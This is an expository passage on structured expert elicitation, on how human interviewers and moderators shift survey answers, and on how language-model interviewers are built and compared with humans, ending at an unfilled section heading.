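# Language Models as Interviewers in Structured Expert Elicitation

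## What structured elicitation is and what the interviewer does in it

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining experts' judgements about unknown quantities, usually as probabilities. Governments, companies and researchers use it when they must make a decision before data are available. They might ask how much chronic illness a country will have in twenty years, how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, or how much an invasive species will cost a fishery. A facilitator, called an interviewer when the work is one to one, explains the questions, draws out the answers and writes them down. Researchers have recently begun to use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as interviewers, though so far mostly with members of the public. How a model could affect people's answers depends on what an interviewer does.

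### Why decisions rest on experts, and why a casual chat will not do

Expert judgement is a substitute for measurement, and it suits only some questions. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as a good target, because it is measurable in theory but not in practice. The speed of light is unsuitable because physicists can measure it, and the behaviour of a god is unsuitable because no relevant expertise exists. Harm from AI systems poses a similar problem to toxicity. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) asked experts for estimates of AI-assisted cyber attacks because so little data on actual harm exists.

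Experts are still mostly consulted informally, and often nobody can reconstruct the process afterwards. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the British body that judges whether treatments are worth their cost. Expert opinion was used in 23 of them and supplied 173 of the numbers in the analyses. Only four appraisals included details of the method, such as a questionnaire or a transcript.

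Careless questions bias the answers, and in a meeting junior people defer to senior ones and a forceful speaker can sway the group. Picking the most eminent person doesn't solve this, since credentials and peer recommendation are poor guides to who judges uncertain facts well. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 studies in which established experts gave ranges for quantities that the analysts could check. Only 87 experts passed, and 233 failed, a conventional statistical test of whether the truth fell inside their ranges about as often as they had said it would.

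Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, dismiss unstructured methods as "simply unscientific". For them, a structured procedure consults more than one expert, avoids free-form round-table discussion, and asks only questions whose answers someone could in principle verify. The argument for using some structure is much stronger than the argument for any particular procedure. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares the main procedures. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, explains why. Such an experiment would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, answering questions in their own field whose answers later became known.

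### Degrees of belief, quantiles and credible intervals

O'Hagan, a statistician, asks people on his training courses to estimate how long a taxi journey will take on a particular Friday. The driver must get a customer from the town of Great Missenden to Heathrow Airport, 22 miles away, by 17:45. Google Maps estimates that the drive takes 33 minutes in usual traffic.

A subjective probability is a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. The driver might give a probability of 0.7 to getting there in under an hour. Another driver might say 0.5, and neither is necessarily mistaken, because they know different things about the road.

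A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. Suppose the driver's 5% quantile is 35 minutes, her 50% quantile (the median) is 50 minutes and her 95% quantile is 90 minutes. She thinks the trip is equally likely to take more or less than 50 minutes, and has a one in twenty chance of taking longer than 90. The range from 35 to 90 minutes is her 90% credible interval, which means she believes with 90% probability that the true time lies inside it. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten of her 90% intervals will contain the true value.

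People are not naturally precise about such numbers. O'Hagan asked some participants first for a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others first for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups gave about 90 minutes on average. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people understand both phrases as "very likely", so an interviewer who writes "95%" next to the answer may be adding precision.

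Colson and Cooke point out that elicitation is the only way to find out what an expert believes, so analysts can compare a stated probability with reality but not with the belief behind it. If an interviewer nudges an answer, analysts have no uninfluenced answer to compare it with.

### Four procedures

The established procedures differ mainly in how much the experts learn from one another before they give a final answer.

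| Procedure | Who speaks to whom | Do experts discuss? | How judgements combine | What the facilitator must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Each expert answers the facilitator in writing and gets back an anonymous group summary | Not in the classical form | A statistic such as the median, or an average of the experts' distributions | Write questions, summarise answers and reasons, run the rounds |
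| SHELF | Experts answer privately, then talk as a group | Yes, at length | The group agrees on one distribution | Train, chair, challenge individuals and the group |
| IDEA | Experts answer privately, talk as a group, then answer privately again | Yes, without seeking consensus | An average of the second answers, sometimes weighted | Graph the first answers, draw out reasons, clear up ambiguity |
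| Cooke's classical model | Each expert answers the interviewer separately | Not about their answers | An average weighted by past accuracy | Elicit quantiles, score the experts, explain the scoring |

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, devised Delphi, the oldest of these methods, in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes it as a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". A classical panel may begin by nominating the issues. Panellists then answer closed questions and give reasons, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, and each panellist keeps or revises the original answer. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions usually converge, mostly between the first round and the second, and that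 accuracy rose with repetition where RAND could check it. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) warns that extra rounds can lead panellists to drop out, or to give in to the majority just to be finished. Anonymity protects the experts from the influence of each other's status. It also means that they learn about each other's reasoning only through the organisers' summary, so a slanted summary would reach everyone.

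In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, the experts meet in person. In July 2014 O'Hagan ran a SHELF workshop for a project that the UK Department of Health had commissioned. Five experts, among them an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Training, a practice run and a review of the evidence took the morning, and the group began work on the quantity at 14:15. Each expert wrote down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles, an order that SHELF's developers chose to limit overconfidence and anchoring. O'Hagan then revealed all the answers, and the group discussed why they differed.

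Experts rarely come to hold the same belief, so in the last step of SHELF the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. O'Hagan has never seen a group fail to agree on this. But groups can agree for bad reasons, and he tells facilitators to suspect groupthink when the group is more certain than the spread of private answers can justify. The facilitator also has the most direct influence at this step, because one recommended method has the facilitator choose three values and ask the group for the probability that the quantity falls above or below each.

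IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. It keeps the discussion but doesn't require agreement. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an estimate of the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first private round, every expert but one gave a figure of 0.5 or less, and the outlier raised the group mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The example shows that one person or one discussion can greatly change a group's answer, but it can't establish that discussion helps in general. Hanea and colleagues think it usually does, based on a handful of data sets.

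Roger Cooke's classical model involves no group discussion. Experts state quantiles, typically 5%, 50% and 95%, for the quantities of interest and for a set of calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Each expert's weight depends on how accurate they are on the calibration questions and how narrow their ranges are. In a study of shipborne invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions and 41 questions of interest, and seven of the nine received a weight of zero. Weighting all nine equally would have given similar medians but credible intervals 34% wider on average. According to Hanea and colleagues, the facilitator needs a good understanding of the aggregation method but no skill in handling group discussion. In theory, this makes the classical model the easiest of the four for a machine to conduct.

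### The interviewer's tasks

Seven tasks recur across these procedures, though not every procedure includes all of them. They come roughly in this order.

1. *Explain.* The interviewer defines the quantity, says what the answers are for, and teaches the respondent what a median or a quartile is. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi panel with probability distributions failed at this point: organisers emailed detailed instructions, and the experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.
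2. *Ask.* The interviewer puts the questions, in a chosen wording and order, with or without background figures. Hemming and colleagues advise holding background information back until after the first round, because experts can latch on to irrelevant numbers in it.
3. *Probe.* The interviewer asks for reasons and tests the answer. In SHELF, the facilitator tells experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. If they find the report believable, the range is too narrow.
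4. *Convert to numbers.* Somebody has to turn what the respondent said into the form that the analysis needs. In IDEA an expert gives a best guess, a low and a high estimate, and a level of confidence, and the analyst rescales the range to a common level. An expert who guesses 50, with a range of 40 to 70 and 60% confidence, gets an 80% interval of about 37 to 77. She said neither number.
5. *Read back.* The respondent therefore needs to see the result and have a chance to reject it. When O'Hagan fitted a curve to the 2035 group's probabilities, he pointed out that it ruled out any fall in the illness rate of more than 2%. The experts accepted that as close enough.
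6. *Record.* The record should let an outsider judge how the numbers came about. O'Hagan admits a lapse in his own: the group settled on a probability that looked low beside the private answers, he questioned it, and the experts defended it, but the record omits the exchange.
7. *Moderate.* With a group, the facilitator brings in quiet members, restrains talkative ones, stops repetition, and keeps an argument from gaining weight merely because two people made it.

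A human facilitator can bias the answers at each of these points, through the example they choose for the explanation, by probing only the answers that seem odd, or by leaving something out of a summary. Hanea and colleagues found no study of how much facilitators do this in expert panels, so the extent of the bias is an open question.

### Facts, opinions and preferences

The same tasks appear in research that doesn't involve estimating facts. Opinion surveys collect people's views, for instance on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. In a preference survey, people choose between options, such as a cheap slow train and a fast expensive one, so that researchers can work out how much people value each feature. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, talks in moderated small groups and answers again, a sequence close to IDEA's.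 Delphi is also used outside factual estimation. Khodyakov and colleagues describe panels in which clinicians rate the appropriateness of treatments on a nine-point scale, and others in which patients or citizens set priorities on issues with no right or wrong answer.

The starfish estimate could be checked against a true value, so we can say that the discussion moved the group in the right direction. Opinions on the car ban can't be checked this way. If a deliberative group becomes ten percentage points more favourable to the ban, its members may have learned something or the moderator may have steered them, and the final answers would look the same either way. Calibration questions can't help, because no expert has a track record of being right about what people ought to want. Researchers can still randomly assign people to different interviewers or wordings and compare the results. A difference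 would show that the interviewer or wording affected the answers, but not which group's answers were better.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Colson and Cooke concede that analysts seldom observe the quantity they asked experts about, and use calibration questions as a substitute. Facts and values also get mixed, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge, because scientific judgement itself involves values.

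### An AI interviewer is not a simulated expert

A language model can either ask the questions in an interview or answer them. An AI interviewer questions a human respondent and decides, within set limits, what to ask next. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a trained person or a small language model. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), the model is given an agenda and ground rules and interviews people about their attitudes by text or voice. In both cases people give the answers, and the worry is that the model may change those answers.

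A simulated expert is a language model that answers the elicitation questions in place of a human. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built whole panels of simulated experts. They gave a model five expert personas, collected an estimate and a written rationale from each, had a model acting as mediator summarise the answers, and in the multi-round studies let the personas revise. No human took part after the researchers had specified the problem. In one test, the panels predicted how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks, so the panels had been relying on the models' prior knowledge of particular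 systems. The panels' uncertainty ranges were less reliable than their estimates. Across models and benchmarks, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true value in 39 to 80% of cases.

These results are evidence about whether a model knows enough to replace an expert, not about whether it can question an expert without influencing the answer. The mediator in *Scalable Delphi* does a facilitator's job, but only other models read its summaries.

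The roles of interviewer and estimator are easy to confuse because they appear in the same projects. Murray and colleagues use IDEA with human experts and also explore language models as additional estimators, because few people know both AI and a particular field of risk. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) listed simulated experts, human specialists and human forecasters as possible sources of estimates, though some doubted that anyone had yet shown using simulated experts to be valid. Saying that an elicitation "used a language model" therefore doesn't specify whether the model asked the questions or answered them.

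## How human interviewers and facilitators change answers

Human interviewers change answers too, and survey researchers have spent decades measuring by how much. Their figures are the baseline for judging a language model as an interviewer. If a model shifts answers by three percentage points, for example, it is an improvement only where human interviewers shift them by more. The best measurements come from surveys of the public. Researchers know much less about how interviewers affect experts, and almost nothing about how facilitators affect expert panels.

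### How the interviewer gets into the answer

Respondents can often judge an interviewer's sex and rough age, and may guess at race and education, and some adjust their answers in response. Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, write that answers may also vary with the interviewer's personality, experience, attitudes and voice. These traits change little between interviews, so they tend to push the answers of all of one interviewer's respondents in the same direction.

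Interviewers also differ in how they read. Some misread or reword questions, and most get faster as they gain experience.

Interviewers can also change answers by how they probe. Suppose a respondent says "I don't know" when asked about a new road. One interviewer writes that down and moves on. Another waits a moment, asks for a best guess and gets one. A third asks "So you'd be against it, then?", which survey methodologists call a directive probe because it suggests the answer. These interviewers would report different levels of opposition to the road even if they had questioned identical people.

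Finally, some respondents misreport their drinking or voting to an interviewer to look good. *Facing the experts*, a review by Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, reports that many studies, though not all, find more of this in interviews than in questionnaires that people fill in alone. That is one reason to expect more candour with a machine. According to the same review, it is unclear whether the problem matters in a typical expert elicitation, where few questions touch on social norms. An expert might still give too narrow a range to seem well informed.

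Two interviewers' results can also differ because the interviewers persuade different sorts of people to take part, even if both record accurate answers. West and Blom (2017), in *Explaining interviewer effects*, review attempts to trace differences between interviewers' results to characteristics such as the interviewer's gender.

### Fixed words or fixed meaning

The usual remedy is standardised interviewing, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written, record the answer as given, and follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting a better one. Olson and colleagues call this the gold standard, but add that survey organisations vary widely in how they train and monitor interviewers, who often abandon the script when a question is sensitive or difficult.

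The script can also cause errors. Suppose a government survey asks whether a household has bought any furniture, and the respondent has just bought a floor lamp. A strictly standardised interviewer can't say whether a lamp counts, so respondents decide for themselves, and they decide differently. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer instead explains the survey's definition of furniture.

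*Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (Schober and Conrad, 1997) compared standardized and conversational interviewing in a laboratory. Respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, so the researchers knew the correct answers. When the fictional circumstances clearly fitted the question, answers were almost perfectly accurate in both kinds of interview. When the fit was unclear, conversational interviewing raised accuracy by almost 60 percentage points, but the interviews took much longer.

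In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, Conrad and Schober (2000) report a field experiment with a similar result. Interviewers asked people from a national sample the same factual questions twice. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was conversational for half of them. That half changed their answers more often, and for reasons closer to the official definitions.

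Critics object that interviewers who are free to explain questions can also lead respondents towards particular answers. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, accept that conversational interviewing may standardise the meaning of questions but cannot guarantee that interviewers behave alike. The objection looks stronger for opinion questions, because nobody can define the right amount of concern about immigration the way a statistical agency can define furniture. Even so, Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, found that the benefits extended to opinion questions and did not depend on the interviewer.

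Expert elicitation is conversational by design, because the facilitator has to explain quantiles, clear up ambiguities and challenge ranges. Its interviewer effects may therefore not be as low as those in standardised surveys. The same may be true of interviews in which a language model writes its own follow-up questions.

### Interviewer variance

If a survey organisation assigns respondents to interviewers at random and the interviewers have no effect on the answers, the interviewers' average results will differ only by chance. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how much they differ beyond that, as the share of the total variance in answers that lies between interviewers. It ranges from 0, when it makes no difference who asks, to 1, when an answer depends entirely on who asks. Without random assignment, an interviewer who worked only in a rich suburb would appear to cause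 higher reported incomes.

Olson and colleagues report values from 0.001 to 0.20 and above, with medians typically below 0.02. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects without random assignment, gives 0.03 as a typical value. These figures are less certain than they look. *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* reports unstable estimates across nine surveys, because most of the surveys used only 30 to 40 interviewers. Pooling the estimates gave somewhat smaller values than earlier research. So 0.02 is a reasonable round number for an ordinary question, but some questions will be far from it.

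A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it has a large effect on a survey's precision. To see why, treat each answer as the sum of an overall average, a deviation due to the interviewer and a deviation due to the respondent. Set the total variance of an answer at 1. The interviewer part then has variance ρ, and the respondent part has variance 1 − ρ. Averaging over n respondents divides the respondent part by n, but it divides the interviewer part only by the number of interviewers, k:

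variance of the mean = (1 − ρ)/n + ρ/k

If each interviewer conducts m interviews, so that n = k × m, the right-hand side equals (1/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect, the factor by which interviewers inflate the variance of the survey's average.

Suppose 20 interviewers each interview 50 of a survey's 1,000 respondents, and ρ = 0.02. The variance of the mean is 0.98/1000 + 0.02/20, or about 0.002. Without interviewer effects it would be 0.001. The design effect is 1.98, so the standard error grows by about 40%, and the survey is as precise as one with 505 respondents and no interviewer effects. According to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan, textbook variance formulas usually omit the contribution from interviewers.

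### One interviewer for everyone

If a single interviewer questions all 1,000 people, the variance of the mean becomes 0.98/1000 + 0.02/1, or about 0.021, which is about ten times the variance with 20 interviewers. The survey is then only as precise as one with about 48 independent respondents. Increasing the sample to 100,000 would reduce the variance by less than 5%, because the 0.02 comes from the interviewer and doesn't shrink as respondents are added.

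The survey's own standard error doesn't include the interviewer's effect. Analysts calculate the standard error from the spread of answers among respondents, and an interviewer who shifts everyone by the same amount leaves that spread unchanged. In this example the analyst would calculate a standard error of 0.031, but the true one is 0.145. If interviewers' deviations follow a bell curve, the analyst's 95% confidence interval would contain the average interviewer's result about one time in three.

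As an example, the table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for a survey of 1,000 people asked a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split.

| ρ | What the analyst calculates | True value with 20 interviewers | True value with one interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 5.2 | 22.4 |

A language model that interviews every respondent is a single interviewer in this sense. Any variation in how it words its probes largely averages out over a thousand interviews, but a stable habit, such as asking for downsides more often than benefits, does not.

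Applying the middle row of the table to a model assumes that the model deviates from the average human interviewer about as much as a typical human interviewer does. It might deviate less, because a model in a text chat has no face or accent, doesn't misread the question and doesn't speed up over the months. If it only presents fixed questions, the top row may be more accurate. But it might deviate more, because the human figures come largely from interviewers with scripts and rules against directive probing, and a model that improvises has more room to influence people. The calculation estimates how much damage a deviation of typical human size would do, but it doesn't establish that any particular model has one.

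The deviation matters less for comparisons between groups or years. If a model raises everyone's answers by five points in both years, the difference between men and women is still correct, and so is the change from one year to the next. But if the organisers switch to a newer model between surveys, any difference in how the two models shift answers would look like a change of opinion.

Even human surveys give an incomplete baseline, because ρ measures only how interviewers differ from one another and does not capture any bias they all share. Researchers have studied shared bias much less, since measuring it usually requires knowing the true answer.

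### Does an interviewer change what experts say?

The closest evidence on experts comes from comparing elicitations with and without an interviewer in the room. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini) combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts estimated the 2030 costs of five energy technologies. It measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90% and 10% quantiles, divided by the median. An expert who gives 6, 10 and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour scores (16 − 6)/10, or 1.

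Nemet and colleagues found that experts gave ranges 33% wider in person than online or by mail, after adjusting for the technology, the type of expert and the assumed research funding. Experts who answered in person also gave more optimistic best cases. A plausible explanation is that an interviewer has time to warn experts about overconfidence and to ask what could make the outcome more extreme.

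But each of the 16 studies used only one mode, so the in-person and remote studies may also have differed in wording, background material or recruitment. For comparing modes, the effective sample size is closer to the 16 studies than to the 169 experts. The standard errors account for repeated answers by the same expert but not for what experts in the same study had in common, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

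*Facing the experts* compares answers to the same questions about carbon capture from 15 interviews, mostly with Americans, and from a web survey that 12 people completed, ten of them from the European Union. The two sets of answers differed, and it was unclear which was better. They might have differed even if everyone had been interviewed, since Nemet and colleagues found that EU experts were generally more confident than American ones.

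Random assignment avoids this problem. Baker, Cruickshank and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation*, randomly assigned students at the University of Massachusetts to an interview or an online form. The students stood in for experts on matters they knew, such as how long they would wait for a lift in the library, and the researchers could check the answers within months. Thirty-nine students completed an interview and 34 completed the form.

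The researchers found no significant overall difference in uncertainty or accuracy between students interviewed in person and those who answered online. Ranges averaged 0.82 in person and 0.86 online on the same kind of measure that Nemet and colleagues used, though with 5% and 95% quantiles. The true value fell outside the students' 90% ranges 55% of the time in person and 51% of the time online, rather than the expected 10% or so. The interviewed students were about as overconfident as the online students even though the interviewer had asked them to explain what might make the true value fall below their low estimate, a standard remedy for overconfidence. A typical interview lasted 90 minutes, while students working alone online spent about 36 minutes.

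This experiment is limited too, because the researchers could compare only seven of their 20 questions. They had to drop eight because the online form showed a starting range that excluded the true value and anchored the students' answers. An interviewer who let students choose their own numbers avoided that error, so the comparison leaves out many of the questions on which an interviewer helped most. In a real elicitation, nobody would have known the true values, and the bad answers might have gone into the analysis. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) describes a similar problem in clinical trials, where it is not uncommon for experts who fill in questionnaires without a statistician's help to answer on the wrong scale.

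One graduate student, a former school teacher, conducted all the interviews in the in-person half of the experiment, and another interviewer might have obtained wider ranges. The researchers also treated 503 answers as independent in their statistical tests, although each student had supplied about seven, so the experiment was less able to detect a small difference than they calculated.

The results may conflict because the extra width that Nemet and colleagues found came from other differences between the studies. Or interviews may widen the ranges of professionals thinking about costs far in the future, but not those of students thinking about a lift. The randomised experiment is better evidence that an interviewer's presence does not automatically affect uncertainty, but it used seven simple questions and no professional experts. Baker and colleagues call for field tests with real experts,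 and suggested in 2019 that artificial intelligence might someday give online elicitation the back-and-forth of an interview.

### The missing research on facilitators

Comparing interviews with web forms doesn't measure how much facilitators differ from one another. Nobody seems to have filled the gap in facilitator research that Hanea and colleagues noted in 2021. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 sets of guidelines and found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support. It also reported three experiments, on ways of recording judgements, on extrapolating to new populations and on revising estimates after seeing a group summary, but none varied the facilitator. *Facilitator-Led vs. Remote Components Within Structured Expert Elicitation of Survival Outcomes* (Forsyth, Ren and Jen,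 November 2025) compared the facilitated and remote parts of six studies. It reported concerns about how well experts understood remote training, but didn't estimate how far a facilitator shifts answers.

Ordinary practice makes such an estimate hard to get. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), a study of Delphi panels that use AI, defends its use of a single senior facilitator as standard in consensus research, and recommends future tests with several. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends keeping at least one member of the interview team the same for all experts, to minimise differences. This makes the experts' answers easier to compare, but any habit of that team member then affects every expert and cannot be detected by comparing teams.

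The size of this effect depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for facilitators in expert elicitation. Suppose one facilitator interviews ten experts separately. If ρ is 0.02, as in surveys, the facilitator raises the standard error of the average by only 9%, because chance differences among so few experts dominate. If ρ is 0.3, which is conceivable for someone who spends hours training and challenging the experts, the standard error nearly doubles. In a SHELF workshop, the facilitator also affects how the experts influence one another, which this formula doesn't capture.

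Results from one large project suggest that the interviewer's skill could matter. In 2013 and 2014 the World Health Organization elicited judgements about foodborne disease from 72 experts worldwide, using elicitors who were new to the method and had only rapid training. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, found that only four of the 72 experts (6%) passed the usual test of statistical accuracy, compared with 29% in other studies. But the experts were also new to the method, and the work was done remotely and in five languages. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to these constraints in combination, and their data can't show how much the elicitors' inexperience contributed.

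### Moderators who take sides

Studies of public deliberation offer better evidence about people who lead groups, because researchers have assigned moderators to groups at random. In 2007, students in a politics course at Yale discussed their own coursework and then held a secret vote that was binding on the class. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, divided the 107 students into 24 groups under 12 moderators. Some moderators read out three neutral statements, while others read out three statements in favour of one option and could nod or shake their heads. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

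Students voted first on whether to write three short papers, or one short paper and a long one. With neutral moderators, 17% chose the long paper. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised support for it by about 20 percentage points, and moderators who argued for the short papers raised support for those by about 14. On the exam, 94% of students with neutral moderators preferred a midterm and a final to a single cumulative final, so moderators who argued for the popular option had almost no one left to persuade. Moderators who argued for the cumulative exam reduced support for the midterm and final by about 20 points.

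These are large effects for three scripted statements in a 15-minute discussion, and some moderators complained that the script paralysed them. But the size of the effects is uncertain. Spada and Vreeland assigned each moderator's position to a whole group, but their main tests treat students' answers as independent. If, for illustration, answers within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the standard errors would be about 30% larger and the shift towards the long paper would be borderline significant. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the accompanying arguments. An expert panel might resist both better than students do, or worse if the facilitator seems knowledgeable. Spada and Vreeland cite laboratory experiments by Park in which moderators with more apparent expertise had more influence.

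Moderators can influence a group even without a script. In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national consultation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to groups. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and groups moved towards their leader's own preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups could have influenced the leaders. However, that would explain the pattern only if a leader were both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

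Other studies found no clear effect from facilitators. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues ran a national deliberation in Tanzania on how to spend natural gas revenues, and saw no evidence that facilitators had affected the results. In an experiment that Spada and Vreeland also describe, Farrar and colleagues compared active with passive moderators, none of whom expressed opinions, and found no robust difference in the groups' policy views. This is consistent with a moderator's opinions influencing a group more than the moderator's activity does, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

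Even a neutral rule can favour one side. Spada and Vreeland told randomly chosen groups that everyone had to speak once before anyone spoke twice, and could speak for at most one minute at a time. In the vote on papers, the rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator had argued. It had no significant effect in the vote on exams, perhaps because so few students held the minority view.

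## How an AI interviewer works and how it compares with a human

An AI interviewer is a language model inside a larger program, which sends the model text and gets back the next thing to say to the respondent. Researchers choose how much of the interview to script, and the more they leave to the model, the more chances it has to influence the answers. Several groups have compared such systems with human interviewers, mostly using models from 2024 and 2025 that are well behind today's best.

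### One turn of an interview

Suppose a model is interviewing a student about getting help with her coursework. It has asked her to describe a time when she needed help and got it, and she types that a friend explained regression to her before an exam. The model now has to write the next message.

A language model retains nothing from one message to the next, so the program sends it everything it needs each time. This text, the prompt, usually has three parts. The first is the interview guide, which lists the questions or topics the researchers want to cover, sometimes with sample follow-ups. The second is a set of instructions for how the model should behave, such as asking one question at a time and never suggesting an answer. The third is the whole conversation so far, ending with the student's message about her friend.

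The system then either probes, for example by asking why she went to that friend, or moves on to the next question in the guide. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that makes this choice through separate requests to a model, each with a yes-or-no answer. Before each main question, the platform checks whether the student has already covered it. Before each probe, it checks whether she has refused to answer, and after each probe, whether she has had enough follow-ups on this question. If there is more to ask, the platform sends another request for the model to write the probe.

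Ideally, something would also check the probe before the student sees it. AInterviewer's yes-or-no checks control the order and length of the interview, but none tests whether a probe is leading. Researchers can rehearse an interview with simulated respondents, which should reveal recurring faults in a model's questions but can't catch a one-off bad question in a live interview. Gårdhus and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still steer a conversation towards unintended topics.

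Finally, the system needs a stopping rule. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) leave the decision to the model. They prompt it to reply with a four-character code when no questions remain or the respondent wants to stop, and with a different code if the respondent writes something legally or ethically problematic. When the program detects either code, it shows the respondent a prewritten message instead and closes the chat.

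### How much the model writes

Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, had a model read out a fixed questionnaire over the phone. AInterviewer lets researchers fix the main questions word for word while the model writes the probes. Geiecke and Jaravel use one long prompt that sets a topic and an opening question and lets the model ask up to about 30 questions in its own words.

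| Design | Main questions | Follow-ups | What ends a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The researchers' exact words | Only requests to clarify or to choose an option | The questionnaire's own rules |
| Scripted questions with model-written probes | The researchers' words, which a model may rephrase if they allow it | A model writes them, guided by examples | Separate yes-or-no checks and a limit on probes |
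| Free interview under one prompt | The researchers fix the first, and the model writes the rest | The same model writes them | The same model decides |

The trade-off resembles the one between standardised and conversational interviewing by humans. In a free interview, the interviewer can follow up on anything the respondent says, but two respondents may answer quite different questions.

Response speed also matters. Geiecke and Jaravel report that words from their single model appear almost immediately, whereas respondents to an earlier system by Chopra and Haaland, which split the work among several model calls, usually waited two to nine seconds. However, the simpler design relies on the model to follow its instructions. Geiecke and Jaravel's prompt tells the model to ask only one question per message, and they report that models had difficulty doing this consistently.

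Prompts also don't transfer reliably from one model to another. *AI Conversational Interviewing* had tuned its prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o when the company released GPT-5, just before fieldwork was due to begin. In pre-tests, GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many probing questions, which made the interviews far too long, so the study went back to GPT-4o. Better prompts might have fixed this, but a generally more capable model isn't automatically a better interviewer.

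### Interviewing by voice

In the usual voice design, speech recognition software turns the respondent's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis software reads it aloud. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of around 5% of English words for the best recognition software, but 10.9% on average when it has to transcribe in real time. Most such errors would do little harm in a conversation about politics, but mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" in an expert elicitation would change the result.

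Converting speech to text also removes tone of voice, so the model can't distinguish a confident "about forty" from a hesitant one. Some newer models process sound directly, and *AI Conversational Interviewing* used one of these for its voice interviews. But the software still has to judge when someone has finished speaking. In pre-tests, some respondents felt the interviewer cut in while they were thinking, so the team adjusted the timing. This could be a bigger problem with experts, who may need a long silence to work out a 5% quantile.

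Leybzon and colleagues tested a voice system on 104 members of a panel run by SSRS, an American survey firm. VKL Research, the company that built the system, co-wrote the study. The model read out either 123 questions or a selection of 46. Of the 70 people who answered, 29 hung up during the introduction, which identified the interviewer as an AI. Another 11 quit later and 30 finished. Among those who started the long version, 57% completed it. The study had no group with human interviewers, so we can't tell how many would have hung up on a person.

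Even with a fixed script, the model could affect the data. In an earlier round of calls, a respondent might say "liberal" when the options included "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", and the system would record "somewhat liberal" without asking which one the person meant. Leybzon and colleagues then changed the system to ask. If nobody had noticed the problem, it would have shifted every such answer in the same direction, and the survey's margin of error wouldn't have reflected this bias.

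### Chat interviews with students

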